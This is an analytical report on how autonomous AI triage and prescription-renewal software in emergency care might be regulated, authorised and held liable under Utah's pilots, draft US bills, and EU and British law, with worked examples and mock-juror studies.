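Most standing orders also add care, such as a test or a vaccine, and an unnecessary electrocardiogram does little harm. A system that puts someone at level 4 delays care. Nurses on advice lines provide a precedent for delegating that too, because they use written protocols to tell some callers to stay at home, but they can always choose something more cautious than the protocol. Faulty software also repeats its mistake on every similar patient until somebody finds it, while a nurse who misreads a protocol affects only her own patients.

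### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

Utah has been writing conditions of this kind for software since 2024, when the legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes a state rule for one company's product for a limited time. The head of the agency that regulates the activity, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

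The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains how a company gets an agreement. The company first submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more on the product's clinical scope, technology and risks. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess the longer proposal, and the office tries out the product and looks for ways to make it fail. The agreement may exempt the company from a rule, cap penalties, or give it time, such as 30 days, to correct a violation before any penalty applies.

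Every agreement must limit what the product does and specify the safeguards, what the company tells patients and what it reports to the state. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. Under the Utah Code, the programme's purposes include finding out whether existing or proposed regulation works.

### The Doctronic pilot

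Prescription renewal was the first clinical use the office authorised. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the Doctronic pilot, in which software renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug for a chronic condition. The pilot excludes controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders and injections. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore.

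In the first phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the software may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, who can still refer any of them to a physician at the company. Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. Under the revised agreement, it needs 250 in each group of drugs, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards other medicines. The office must also approve the move. The revision took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

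Even in the second phase, each prescription carries a physician's name, because physicians set the protocol that the software follows. The arrangement closely resembles a standing order, except that no nurse carries out the protocol.

In a letter of 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the programme pending further discussion. According to Tanner, the board argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Public Citizen (2026) supported the board and listed what such an assessment might reveal, including overdue laboratory tests, new side effects and interactions with a drug the patient has since started. It added that the published evidence for such systems had in several cases come from simulations, the companies' own papers or comparisons in quite different settings.

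The objection is serious because a clinician who renews a prescription may discover a problem that nobody asked about. Full physician review during a first phase addresses the objection only until that phase ends. In slides on the board's AI work group, the State of Utah acknowledged that there was no framework for such a system's competency, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses.

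The pilot went ahead anyway. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The board's work group now comments on new proposals, and the office says it will also send them to third-party evaluators. Doctronic was still in the first phase in early November, more than a year after its agreement began. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, so the office has presumably extended it.

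In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals by allowing its software to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams.

### What carries over to triage

Prescription renewals are much easier to delegate than triage. A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, a pharmacist sees the renewal before the patient gets it, and a doubtful request can usually wait a day. Triage software has to assess an unfamiliar patient, nobody checks its decision before it takes effect, and an hour's delay can be fatal. Utah has so far kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots. The office says that nothing is permanently excluded, but that it demands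 more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

Starting with full review and relaxing it only when the evidence supports doing so would suit triage well, as would Utah's rule on incentives. Under that rule, companies must treat handing a case to a person as correct behaviour, and the office writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. A hospital could copy this by refusing to pay a triage developer a fee for each patient the software handles alone.

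For triage software, 250 cases are too few. Every renewal tests whether the software can renew safely, but most triage patients don't have an emergency and so can't show whether the software misses one. If 5% of patients have an emergency, 250 patients include about 12. By the calculation used earlier for ceilings, catching all 12 would rule out only miss rates above about 22%. A department that sees 200 patients a day would take a month to see the 299 emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

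Utah's requirement to qualify separately in each drug group also makes sense for triage complaints, because software that recognises a heart attack from chest pain may not recognise one from nausea. But qualifying for each complaint would be slow. If patients with abdominal pain include one emergency a day, collecting 299 such emergencies would take ten months.

The office also expects companies to publish, every quarter, how often the AI and its human reviewers disagree, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. This is fairer than demanding perfection, but it can hide missed emergencies. In a department where 5% of patients have emergencies, software that missed all of them would still agree with a perfect clinician about 95% of patients. A triage pilot would therefore have to report missed emergencies separately.

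### Assistive, directive and integrated autonomous systems

The draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026, which contains the strict test of meaningful review, would sort clinical AI into three classes. Nonalgorithmic summarises them as follows:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it cannot act on a patient until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
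- A directive system acts on the patient first, following a written protocol that the hospital has approved, and a provider reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, gives treatment or issues prescriptions, and nobody carries out a meaningful review.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement.

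A kiosk might take the complaint and pulse of the woman with nausea, put her at level 4 and tell her to take a seat before any clinician has looked at her. The kiosk is not assistive, because nobody made an affirmative decision. If the hospital has an approved written protocol that covers patients like her, the kiosk is best described as directive, because assigning her a place in the queue is a clinical action that a nurse may review only later. Without a protocol, it looks like an integrated autonomous system. So does a chatbot that tells her at home that she needs no care, because no clinician would ever review that advice.

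The two classes are hard to distinguish. Under the draft, a check made after the output has reached the patient is not a meaningful review, so a directive system also acts without meaningful review. The classes seem to differ instead in the written protocol and in whether triage counts as diagnosis. The kiosk would need an agreement either way, so the distinction matters little in practice.

The boundary with assistive systems matters more, because those systems need no agreement. If a nurse confirms three hundred triage levels a shift without reading them, the hospital can argue that each one was an affirmative decision. The legislature could close this gap by counting a confirmation as an affirmative decision only after a meaningful review.

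A hospital would also have to answer six questions in writing for every AI tool it runs:

1. Which version is running?
2. Which of the three classes is it in?
3. Which patients does the hospital use it on?
4. Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
5. Who hears about it when the tool fails?
6. Who answers a legal claim?

The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence. The hospital also could not make using the tool a condition of employment, so nurses could refuse to use it, similar to how they can decline a standing order. Being able to refuse is less useful at A3, where the software has already acted by the time a nurse could object.

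Hospitals would benefit from answering these questions, though many would probably struggle with the first. But the list omits how many missed emergencies the hospital will accept and what would make it switch the tool off. A protocol for software has to specify both, because it can't leave them to professional judgement as a nurse's protocol can.

### Licensing the AI as a provider

Two rival drafts would give AI companies a licence of their own. The *Clinical AI Services Act* comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation in which state legislators develop model bills. ALEC has posted it for discussion but not adopted it. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, is nearly identical in the parts relevant here.

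Both drafts would create a new type of health care provider, a company that operates clinical AI under a state licence. Any company whose AI can "diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without human supervision of each case would need a licence. Software that only advises would be exempt for chronic and non-critical conditions, but would need a licence for critical or time-sensitive ones if people rely on it in place of a professional's own judgement.

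This fits triage badly, because triage is how a hospital finds out whether a condition is critical. The drafts partly address this by basing the category on what was reasonably apparent at the time rather than on the later diagnosis. Even so, a developer selling advice to triage nurses would have to assume that some patients are critical and plan for the stricter category.

Other provisions would protect triage patients. Companies would have to report adverse events, which include inappropriate triage and failure to escalate care. A new licence would normally be provisional for two years, during which the state could limit the places, patients and conditions it covers, and require physicians to confirm a set number of the AI's decisions first. For a full licence, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Companies would have to keep a record of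 each version for two years so that the state could reconstruct how the AI handled a particular patient.

But the drafts also make it hard for a state to refuse or restrict these systems. A general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs votes from six of an advisory board's nine members, and written findings that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with a proven risk. Under ALEC's text, if the state misses its deadline for deciding on an application, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the requirements.

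Routine performance reports would be annual, whereas those in Utah's pilots are monthly. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 5% just after one report, the system would miss an additional 146 emergencies before the next in a department with ten emergencies a day. Reports of individual harm might reveal the problem sooner, but only if somebody connected the harm with the software.

The Cicero Institute argues that shortages and long waits already harm patients, so delay is harmful too, and that nurse practitioners also gained their authority through supervised practice. Both points are fair, and queueing arithmetic supports the first. The comparison with nurse practitioners stops holding once the licence is granted, because an update can change a model overnight, whereas a nurse keeps her training when she changes hospital. A state licence also could not exempt a triage system from federal device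 law. The drafts describe clinical AI as a professional service instead of a device, but a state cannot change the federal definition.

### Evidence first, or payment first

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, takes the opposite view on licensing in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In October 2026 it also published a nonbinding framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the framework's central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and four questions guide its approach to liability and licensure. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, says industry groups have been issuing such guidance in the absence of federal regulation.

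Doctors have an economic interest in keeping AI unlicensed, and the Cicero Institute openly presents its two-thirds rule as a defence against professional turf wars. The doctors' interest is a reason to examine the AMA's position carefully, but not to dismiss it. Utah, which is not hostile to AI companies, also asks for evidence before it grants authority. The main disagreement is over who holds that authority afterwards. A named physician still holds it in Utah's prescribing pilots, whereas the company would hold it under the ALEC and Cicero drafts.

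According to Nonalgorithmic, Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act would have Medicare test payments for AI that does clinical work independently, which Utah allows only under an agreement. The Senate's health committee announced the draft on 29 October 2026 and took comments until 1 December. The payments would give hospitals a strong reason to seek permission to use such AI, though they would not make it lawful.

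If Medicare paid only for patients whom the triage software handled alone, each deferral to a nurse would cost the hospital money, and developers would be under pressure to narrow the range of cases the software treats as doubtful. Paying the same amount whether or not the software defers would avoid this.

### A scope of practice and a safety case

These proposals leave open what a hospital should write down before it lets a system act. Liu and Liu suggest two documents. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under which operating conditions, much as a scope of practice does for a nurse. An autonomy safety case explains why the hospital is justified in granting that authority, and links the justification to evidence from the site where the system will work and to the risks that remain.

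Engineers have long used safety cases for systems such as railways and reactors. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. Writing it down exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unstated. For example, the scope of practice might permit software to place adults with a sore throat in the queue. The safety case would then include the claim that the software misses fewer than 2% of emergencies among them, along with the test results behind that claim. It would also include the assumption that next winter's patients will resemble last winter's, without which the permission would no longer be justified.

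*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a procedure for deciding what goes into the scope of practice. The hospital divides its work into tasks, such as triage prioritisation, and gives each a provisional tier. The tier depends on the task's clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the result and how much the task relies on a physician's judgement. The hospital then looks for reasons to require more review, such as irreversible harm or conflicting information. After that, it decides who may act on the output. Tier 0 covers tasks that physicians may not delegate, including those with time-critical consequences or potentially irreversible harm.

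A strict reading of tier 0 rules out all autonomous triage. But triage involves more than one task. Moving a patient up the queue is urgent but easy to reverse, while telling her to wait can cause irreversible harm. A hospital could therefore let the system move patients up fairly freely, but let it tell patients to wait only when a dangerous delay is very unlikely.

The permission should also depend on how each patient is doing. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that a change in a patient's condition can make a system unsuitable for that patient, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a man walks in with back pain and normal vital signs, and the software sends him to wait. Two hours later he is pale and his pulse is 125. The reasons for letting software decide about him no longer hold, and a safety case should already state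 that a nurse now takes over, who that nurse is and how quickly she must respond.

Liu and Liu apply their method to documented systems and invented scenarios. These examples show how to classify a system, but not that delegation is safe. They also ask for independent studies of how much work the documents create, which is sensible because a safety case will soon stop matching the department if nobody has time to update it.

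### A written delegation for one emergency department

In an invented example, a department sees 200 patients a day, including ten emergencies, and wants software to place low-risk patients in the queue so that nurses have more time for the rest. An emergency here is a patient who turns out to need critical treatment, and a miss is an emergency that the software sends to wait without a nurse's decision.

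| Item | Written condition |
|---|---|
| Authority | Version 4.2 may assign levels 3 to 5 and send patients to the waiting room. It may assign level 2 if it calls a nurse at once. It may not send anyone home. |
| Patients covered | Adults who walk in with one of 20 listed complaints and a full set of vital signs, and who speak a language in which the hospital has tested the software |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, chest pain, trouble breathing, signs of stroke, new confusion, suicidal thoughts, fever during chemotherapy, a second visit within 72 hours, or any vital sign outside the Emergency Severity Index's limits |
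| Deferral rule | A nurse decides if the estimated probability of an emergency is between 1% and 10%, or if the patient asks for a nurse |
| Error ceiling | The software misses fewer than 2% of emergencies among covered patients, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence required | At most 4 misses in 500 past emergencies, then the same result in 500 new ones while a nurse still confirms every level |
| Reviewer workload | No nurse receives more than ten patients an hour, and no deferred patient waits more than ten minutes for her |
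| Later checks | A nurse independently triages one in ten of the patients sent to wait. An assistant repeats everyone's vital signs hourly, and a reading outside the limits or a two-hour wait brings a nurse. |
| Power to stop | Any triage nurse or emergency doctor may suspend the system without giving a reason. Only the medical director and the head of nursing, acting together, may restore it. |

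In Utah this would be a directive system, so the hospital would need an agreement that covered emergency care. Anywhere in the United States, the hospital would also need software that the FDA had authorised to act without a nurse. The woman with nausea would go straight to a nurse, because her heart rate of 108 excludes her.

Suppose the exclusions send 80 of the 200 patients to nurses, including seven of the ten emergencies. Of the other 120, the software passes 30 to a nurse, either as doubtful or as likely emergencies, and sends 90 to wait. The nurses spend four minutes on each of the 80 and six on each of the 30, which takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Independent checks on nine of the 90 add 36 minutes. Triaging all 200 patients at four minutes each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, so the arrangement saves about four hours and 24 minutes of nursing time a day.

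To achieve that saving, the model needs an AUC of about 0.98, on the same bell-curve simplification as before, so that it can catch 98% of the covered emergencies while passing on only 30 patients. At 0.874, the pooled AUC that Ashour and colleagues found for older models, it would have to pass on about 81 of the 120. Even if each of those patients took only the ordinary four minutes, the saving would shrink to about two hours and 20 minutes, and at six minutes each it would disappear. Ranking also tends to become harder once the obvious emergencies have gone to nurses. A hospital should calculate the saving for its own patients before it takes on the risk.

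At three covered emergencies a day, the supervised phase would take about 167 days to reach 500 of them, and the software would save no nursing time during that period. After that, a system exactly at the ceiling would miss about 22 emergencies a year, and whoever signs the document accepts that risk. The signatory ought to compare that number with how many of the same patients the department's nurses miss now, though few hospitals have measured this.

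### Events that suspend authority

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support them fail. In this department, withholding would apply to a single patient, such as one whose oxygen reading is missing. Downgrading would return the system to A2, so that a nurse again confirmed every level. A sudden rise in deferrals from 25% to 40% of covered patients would justify downgrading even if no one had been harmed, because it suggests that the patients or the data have changed.

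Suspension stops the software from assigning any levels. The document could require it if a patient whom the software had sent to wait died or had a cardiac arrest, if the vital-signs feed failed, or if a new version started running before the hospital had tested it. It could also require suspension if the software missed three emergencies in a 30-day period, out of the roughly 90 it would assess in that time.

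The limit of three misses is a compromise. If the true miss rate is 1%, chance alone would produce three or more misses in about 6% of such periods, or roughly once in 16 months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the rule would detect the rise within the first period about 83% of the time. A limit of two would detect it sooner but would suspend a good system about every four months, and staff might then treat suspensions as a nuisance. The count also depends on the quality of follow-up, since a patient who gives up waiting and collapses at home will not appear in the department's records.

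Someone also has to do the work when the software stops. In the simple queue model used earlier, on a busy evening with 14 arrivals an hour, patients seen by one nurse working alongside the software would wait about six minutes on average. Suspending the software would send every arrival to her, and the average wait would rise towards 56 minutes. A second nurse would bring it down to about one minute. The document should therefore name a nurse who can reach the desk within 15 minutes. If the hospital has cut that post to pay for the software, the staff on duty may have the authority to suspend the system but will be very reluctant to do so.

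## Who answers when the system is wrong

A hospital can accept in writing that its triage system will miss some emergencies, but a patient whose emergency the system missed can still sue, and a court then decides who pays.

Suppose another hospital runs an A3 system with looser conditions, which let the software decide about adults with a heart rate of 108. The software estimates a 0.8% chance that the woman with nausea is having an emergency, puts her at level 4 and sends her to wait. Three hours later she collapses. She was having a heart attack, and the delay has permanently weakened her heart. In the United States, she could bring claims against the clinicians on duty, the hospital and the developer.

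### The clinicians on duty

To win a malpractice claim, she has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026*. Breach means that a clinician did something a reasonably careful clinician in the same position would not have done. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when software only advises. But here no nurse or doctor made the decision. Her lawyer would have to find some other lapse, such as a nurse who saw her turn grey and did nothing, or a doctor who approved the protocol knowing that the software was weak on vague symptoms. If the staff did everything reasonably expected of them, nobody breached the standard of care.

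An injured patient can lose her case on causation even if the lapse in her care is obvious. She generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. She can show this if immediate treatment would have given her a 70% chance of full recovery. If the chance was only 40%, she would probably have been injured anyway, and an English court would award nothing for the lost chance, though some American states would compensate her for it.

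In November, the AMA called for laws that would further protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Legal and medical experts cite triage errors as an example, because software can misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing. Doctors have little say in how a company builds such software or how a hospital sets it up, so the AMA thinks it unfair to expect them to protect patients from its errors (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). This patient's claim against the staff is already weak, so she would lose little from such laws if someone else had to pay, but a lot if nobody did.

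### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, but a program is not an employee. If the staff did nothing wrong, a claim against the hospital has to be based on the hospital's own conduct. Chambers lists the selection and implementation of AI, staff training and oversight as possible grounds, and warns that professional liability insurance may not adequately cover AI-related claims.

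The hospital's records would then become evidence. A hospital that bought the system based on a test with only 26 emergencies, or kept using it after deferrals jumped from 25% to 40%, would struggle to defend itself. A hospital that tested the system properly, counted its misses and suspended it when necessary would have a good defence, even though the woman is just as badly hurt. The department in the previous section's example would miss about 22 emergencies a year while keeping to its 2% ceiling, and most of those patients might get nothing because negligence law only compensates harm caused by carelessness.

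A hospital's promises to patients may also support a claim against it. Chambers describes a case in which a health insurer used an algorithm although its policies had promised that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. A federal court let contract claims proceed because of that promise. If a hospital's website promises that a nurse assesses everyone on arrival, a patient's lawyer could make a similar argument.

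### The developer's product

American law recognises several kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect means that the copy in use differed from the intended product, for instance because the developer shipped it with the wrong threshold. For a design defect, many states require the patient to show that a safer design was feasible. A single rule sending every adult with a pulse above 100 to a nurse is a good candidate, because it would have sent her to one. There could be a failure to warn if the developer knew that the model often missed heart attacks without chest pain and did not tell the hospital.

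American courts disagree about whether software is a product. If the FDA gave the system full premarket approval, federal law blocks most state claims about its design. Clearance based on similarity to an older device generally does not block these claims.

Developers have avoided liability by pointing to the doctor's responsibility. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A company that sells software to act without a clinician can hardly rely on such a clause. Nor can it easily rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company that has warned the doctor need not warn the patient, because a patient using a triage chatbot at home has no doctor to receive the warning. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability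 when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI advises patients directly than when it advises a clinician.

Vendors' contracts can also include indemnification clauses that require a hospital to cover the developer's losses. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. Under such a clause, the patient may still be compensated, but the developer has less reason to fix the model.

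### Utah's liability clauses

According to Nonalgorithmic, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care under Utah's draft law of 24 November 2026. The law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

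Suppose a nurse had confirmed level 4 on a screen that also showed the pulse of 108. The patient's lawyer would cite the pulse, while the nurse's lawyer would cite the forty seconds she had and, if the hospital plants test errors, a record showing that its nurses catch one in five of them. The wording has the awkward effect of giving the nurse more protection when the screen shows less. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, who would remain answerable for how they selected, configured, deployed and monitored the system.

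In the woman's actual case, the software acted before any review, and the draft is stricter about systems that do this. It treats anyone who controls such a system as a health care provider, whom a patient can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the authority or "practical ability" to put the system into use, change its settings, restrict it or switch it off. The woman could recover her full damages from any one of them.

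Utah normally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awarded a patient $1 million and put 30% of the fault on the hospital and 70% on a developer that had since gone bankrupt, she would collect only the hospital's $300,000. If the hospital counted as a controller under the draft, she could collect the whole $1 million from it. Hospitals would then have a reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before buying its system.

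The definition of control seems too wide. Nonalgorithmic notes that the definition does not exclude a hospital that configures the system, and it may not exclude nurses either. The written delegation above lets any triage nurse suspend the system, which looks very much like a practical ability to disable it. A cautious hospital lawyer might advise taking that power away from nurses, which would make patients less safe. An exception for individual employees would solve the problem.

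Provider status could also benefit the developer. Utah caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases at $450,000, and a developer sued as a provider might claim the cap.

Under one draft, a regulatory mitigation agreement could give a company relief from licensing rules but could not waive malpractice liability. A draft bill in the Iowa Legislature would instead license the company that operates clinical AI, which would at least identify a responsible company before any harm occurred.

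### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the woman's easiest claim would probably be against the developer. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability law and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether a hospital runs it on its own computers or over the internet. A triage system marketed before that date stays under the old rules until a substantial modification makes it count as a new product.

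The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A miss rate well above what the developer promised is better evidence of a defect than one missed heart attack, since every triage system misses some emergencies. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about pacemakers in 2015. It held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the particular device was faulty.

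An injured patient still has to link the defect to her own injury. Suppose the developer promised that the software would miss no more than 2% of emergencies, but it misses 5%. If a compliant system would have missed two of every five patients the software missed, the defect explains the other three, so there is a 60% chance that it explains her case. If the software missed 3%, the chance would be only 33%. On statistics alone, the defect is the more likely explanation only if the actual miss rate is more than double the promised one.

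The directive eases this burden in two ways. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
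- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what she is trying to prove is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer cannot avoid liability through a contract or by arguing that a nurse should have noticed the error. It also cannot argue that the defect arose after sale if the cause was an update it controlled or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, although member states may exclude that defence.

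None of this applies to a hospital that only uses the software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against hospitals therefore still depend on national law. German law, for instance, presumes an error when a risk that the provider could fully control has materialised, which covers some equipment failures. It is much less certain that this presumption would cover a statistical model that is expected to miss some patients.

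### Duties a British hospital cannot delegate

An NHS trust is responsible for the information patients get at triage, even when the person giving it is not a clinician. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give misleading information about waiting times, whether medical or other staff gave it. A trust would probably owe the same duty when a kiosk gives the information.

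An organisation that outsources work may also still be responsible for it. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old who suffered brain damage in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that an organisation with a vulnerable person in its care can owe a duty that it cannot delegate, which makes it liable if a contractor does the work negligently. This applies only if the person has no control over how the organisation performs the duty, and the contractor was negligent in the function it was hired to perform. The Court of Appeal applied the principle in 2022 to a dental practice whose dentists were self-employed.

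Emergency patients fit most of these conditions well. They depend on the hospital, they can't choose who triages them, and triage is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Negligence is harder to establish. Software cannot be careless, so the woman would have to show that the developer was, for instance by releasing a model after too small a test. The trust could also argue that it had bought equipment instead of delegating a function. That argument is weaker for an A3 system than for a screen that advises a nurse, but no English court seems to have decided the point.

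Product liability is also uncertain in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* found courts reluctant to hold healthcare AI developers liable. New cases may soon test this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

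### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Legal precedents are scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants and used two written cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of a case. The 652 adults who read the brain bleed case gave the following results.

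| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% |
| AI also found no bleed | About 50% |
| AI also found no bleed; participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed; participants learned that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 78.7% sided with the patient in the lung cancer case when the AI had flagged the cancer.

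The results were 56.3% and 72.9%, with about 130 readers for each version. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 28 points, though its direction is fairly clear.

A second study by the team, published in Nature Health in March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist read it once before the flag and again afterwards, 53% thought so. In both versions, a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice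 Liability* (2026).

These experiments are most relevant to decision support. A nurse who lowers the software's level 2 to level 4, and turns out to be wrong, is in much the same position as the radiologist. UMass Memorial's promise not to penalise nurses for overriding its tool would not bind a jury. Entering her own level before seeing the recommendation might help her, as the first reading helped the radiologist. But a triage nurse has only minutes, and nobody can re-examine how a patient looked at the desk the way an expert witness can re-read a scan years later.

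They are much less relevant to the woman at level 4, because the software missed her emergency and no clinician overruled it. The version closest to her case is the one in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. In that version, half the participants still sided with the patient, and the difference from the version without AI is too small to show that agreeing with the software protects a clinician.

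Other research suggests that jurors look more favourably on a doctor for following an AI's advice than for rejecting it mainly when that advice matches standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 2,808 people who judged a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. On a scale from 1 to 7, American laypeople rated the decision 5.45 for reasonableness when the doctor accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and 4.74 when the doctor rejected it. German physicians, who can serve as court experts, rated the same decisions 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated about equally reasonable. This suggests that a nurse is legally safest when she follows software that agrees with the usual triage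 rules, and that departing from both is risky even when she has a good reason.

All of these participants judged written cases without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial.

### Whether liability makes triage safer

The usual argument for liability is that people take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. In triage, a patient whose heart attack the system missed can sue, but one who waited two extra hours behind unnecessary referrals can rarely prove which of them caused the delay. Liability therefore pushes developers to give missed emergencies more weight than the hospital does.

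Suppose a hospital uses the earlier model, with an AUC of 0.874, on 10,000 visits that include 500 emergencies, and counts one missed emergency as ten unnecessary referrals. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold should be 9.1%, and the model misses about 170 emergencies and makes about 1,080 unnecessary referrals. If fear of lawsuits leads the developer to use a ratio of 40 instead, the threshold falls to 2.4%. The model then misses about 51 emergencies but makes about 3,450 unnecessary referrals. By the hospital's own weighting, total harm rises from the equivalent of 2,780 unnecessary referrals to 3,960.

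If the developer had instead left the threshold at 50%, which is too lax, the model would miss about 422 emergencies and total harm would be about 4,260 units. Even the overcautious threshold would be an improvement on that. So liability can make triage better or worse, depending on whether the system was too lax or already cautious enough.

Evidence from ordinary medicine gives limited support to either side. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no association between greater liability risk and better care. Daniel Waxman and colleagues (2014) examined emergency care in Texas, Georgia and South Carolina after those states made it much harder to sue emergency physicians. Doctors ordered no fewer advanced scans and admitted no fewer patients in any state, although charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia. Defensive medicine may therefore depend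 less on the law than doctors believe. The law could have a stronger effect on software, because a developer can change the triage threshold for every patient in an afternoon.

The greater danger is probably that systems will defer too many patients to nurses. A developer can reduce its risk of liability by deferring more patients, or by adding a confirmation button so that its product no longer acts alone. Under Utah's draft, a confirmation by a nurse with too little time is not a meaningful review, so the strict rule for controllers should still apply. But the developer could argue that the nurse made the decision, and the patient would then need evidence of how little time the nurse had. Courts could counter this by asking who decided in practice, and by treating a hospital as itself negligent if it sends nurses more deferred patients than they can assess.

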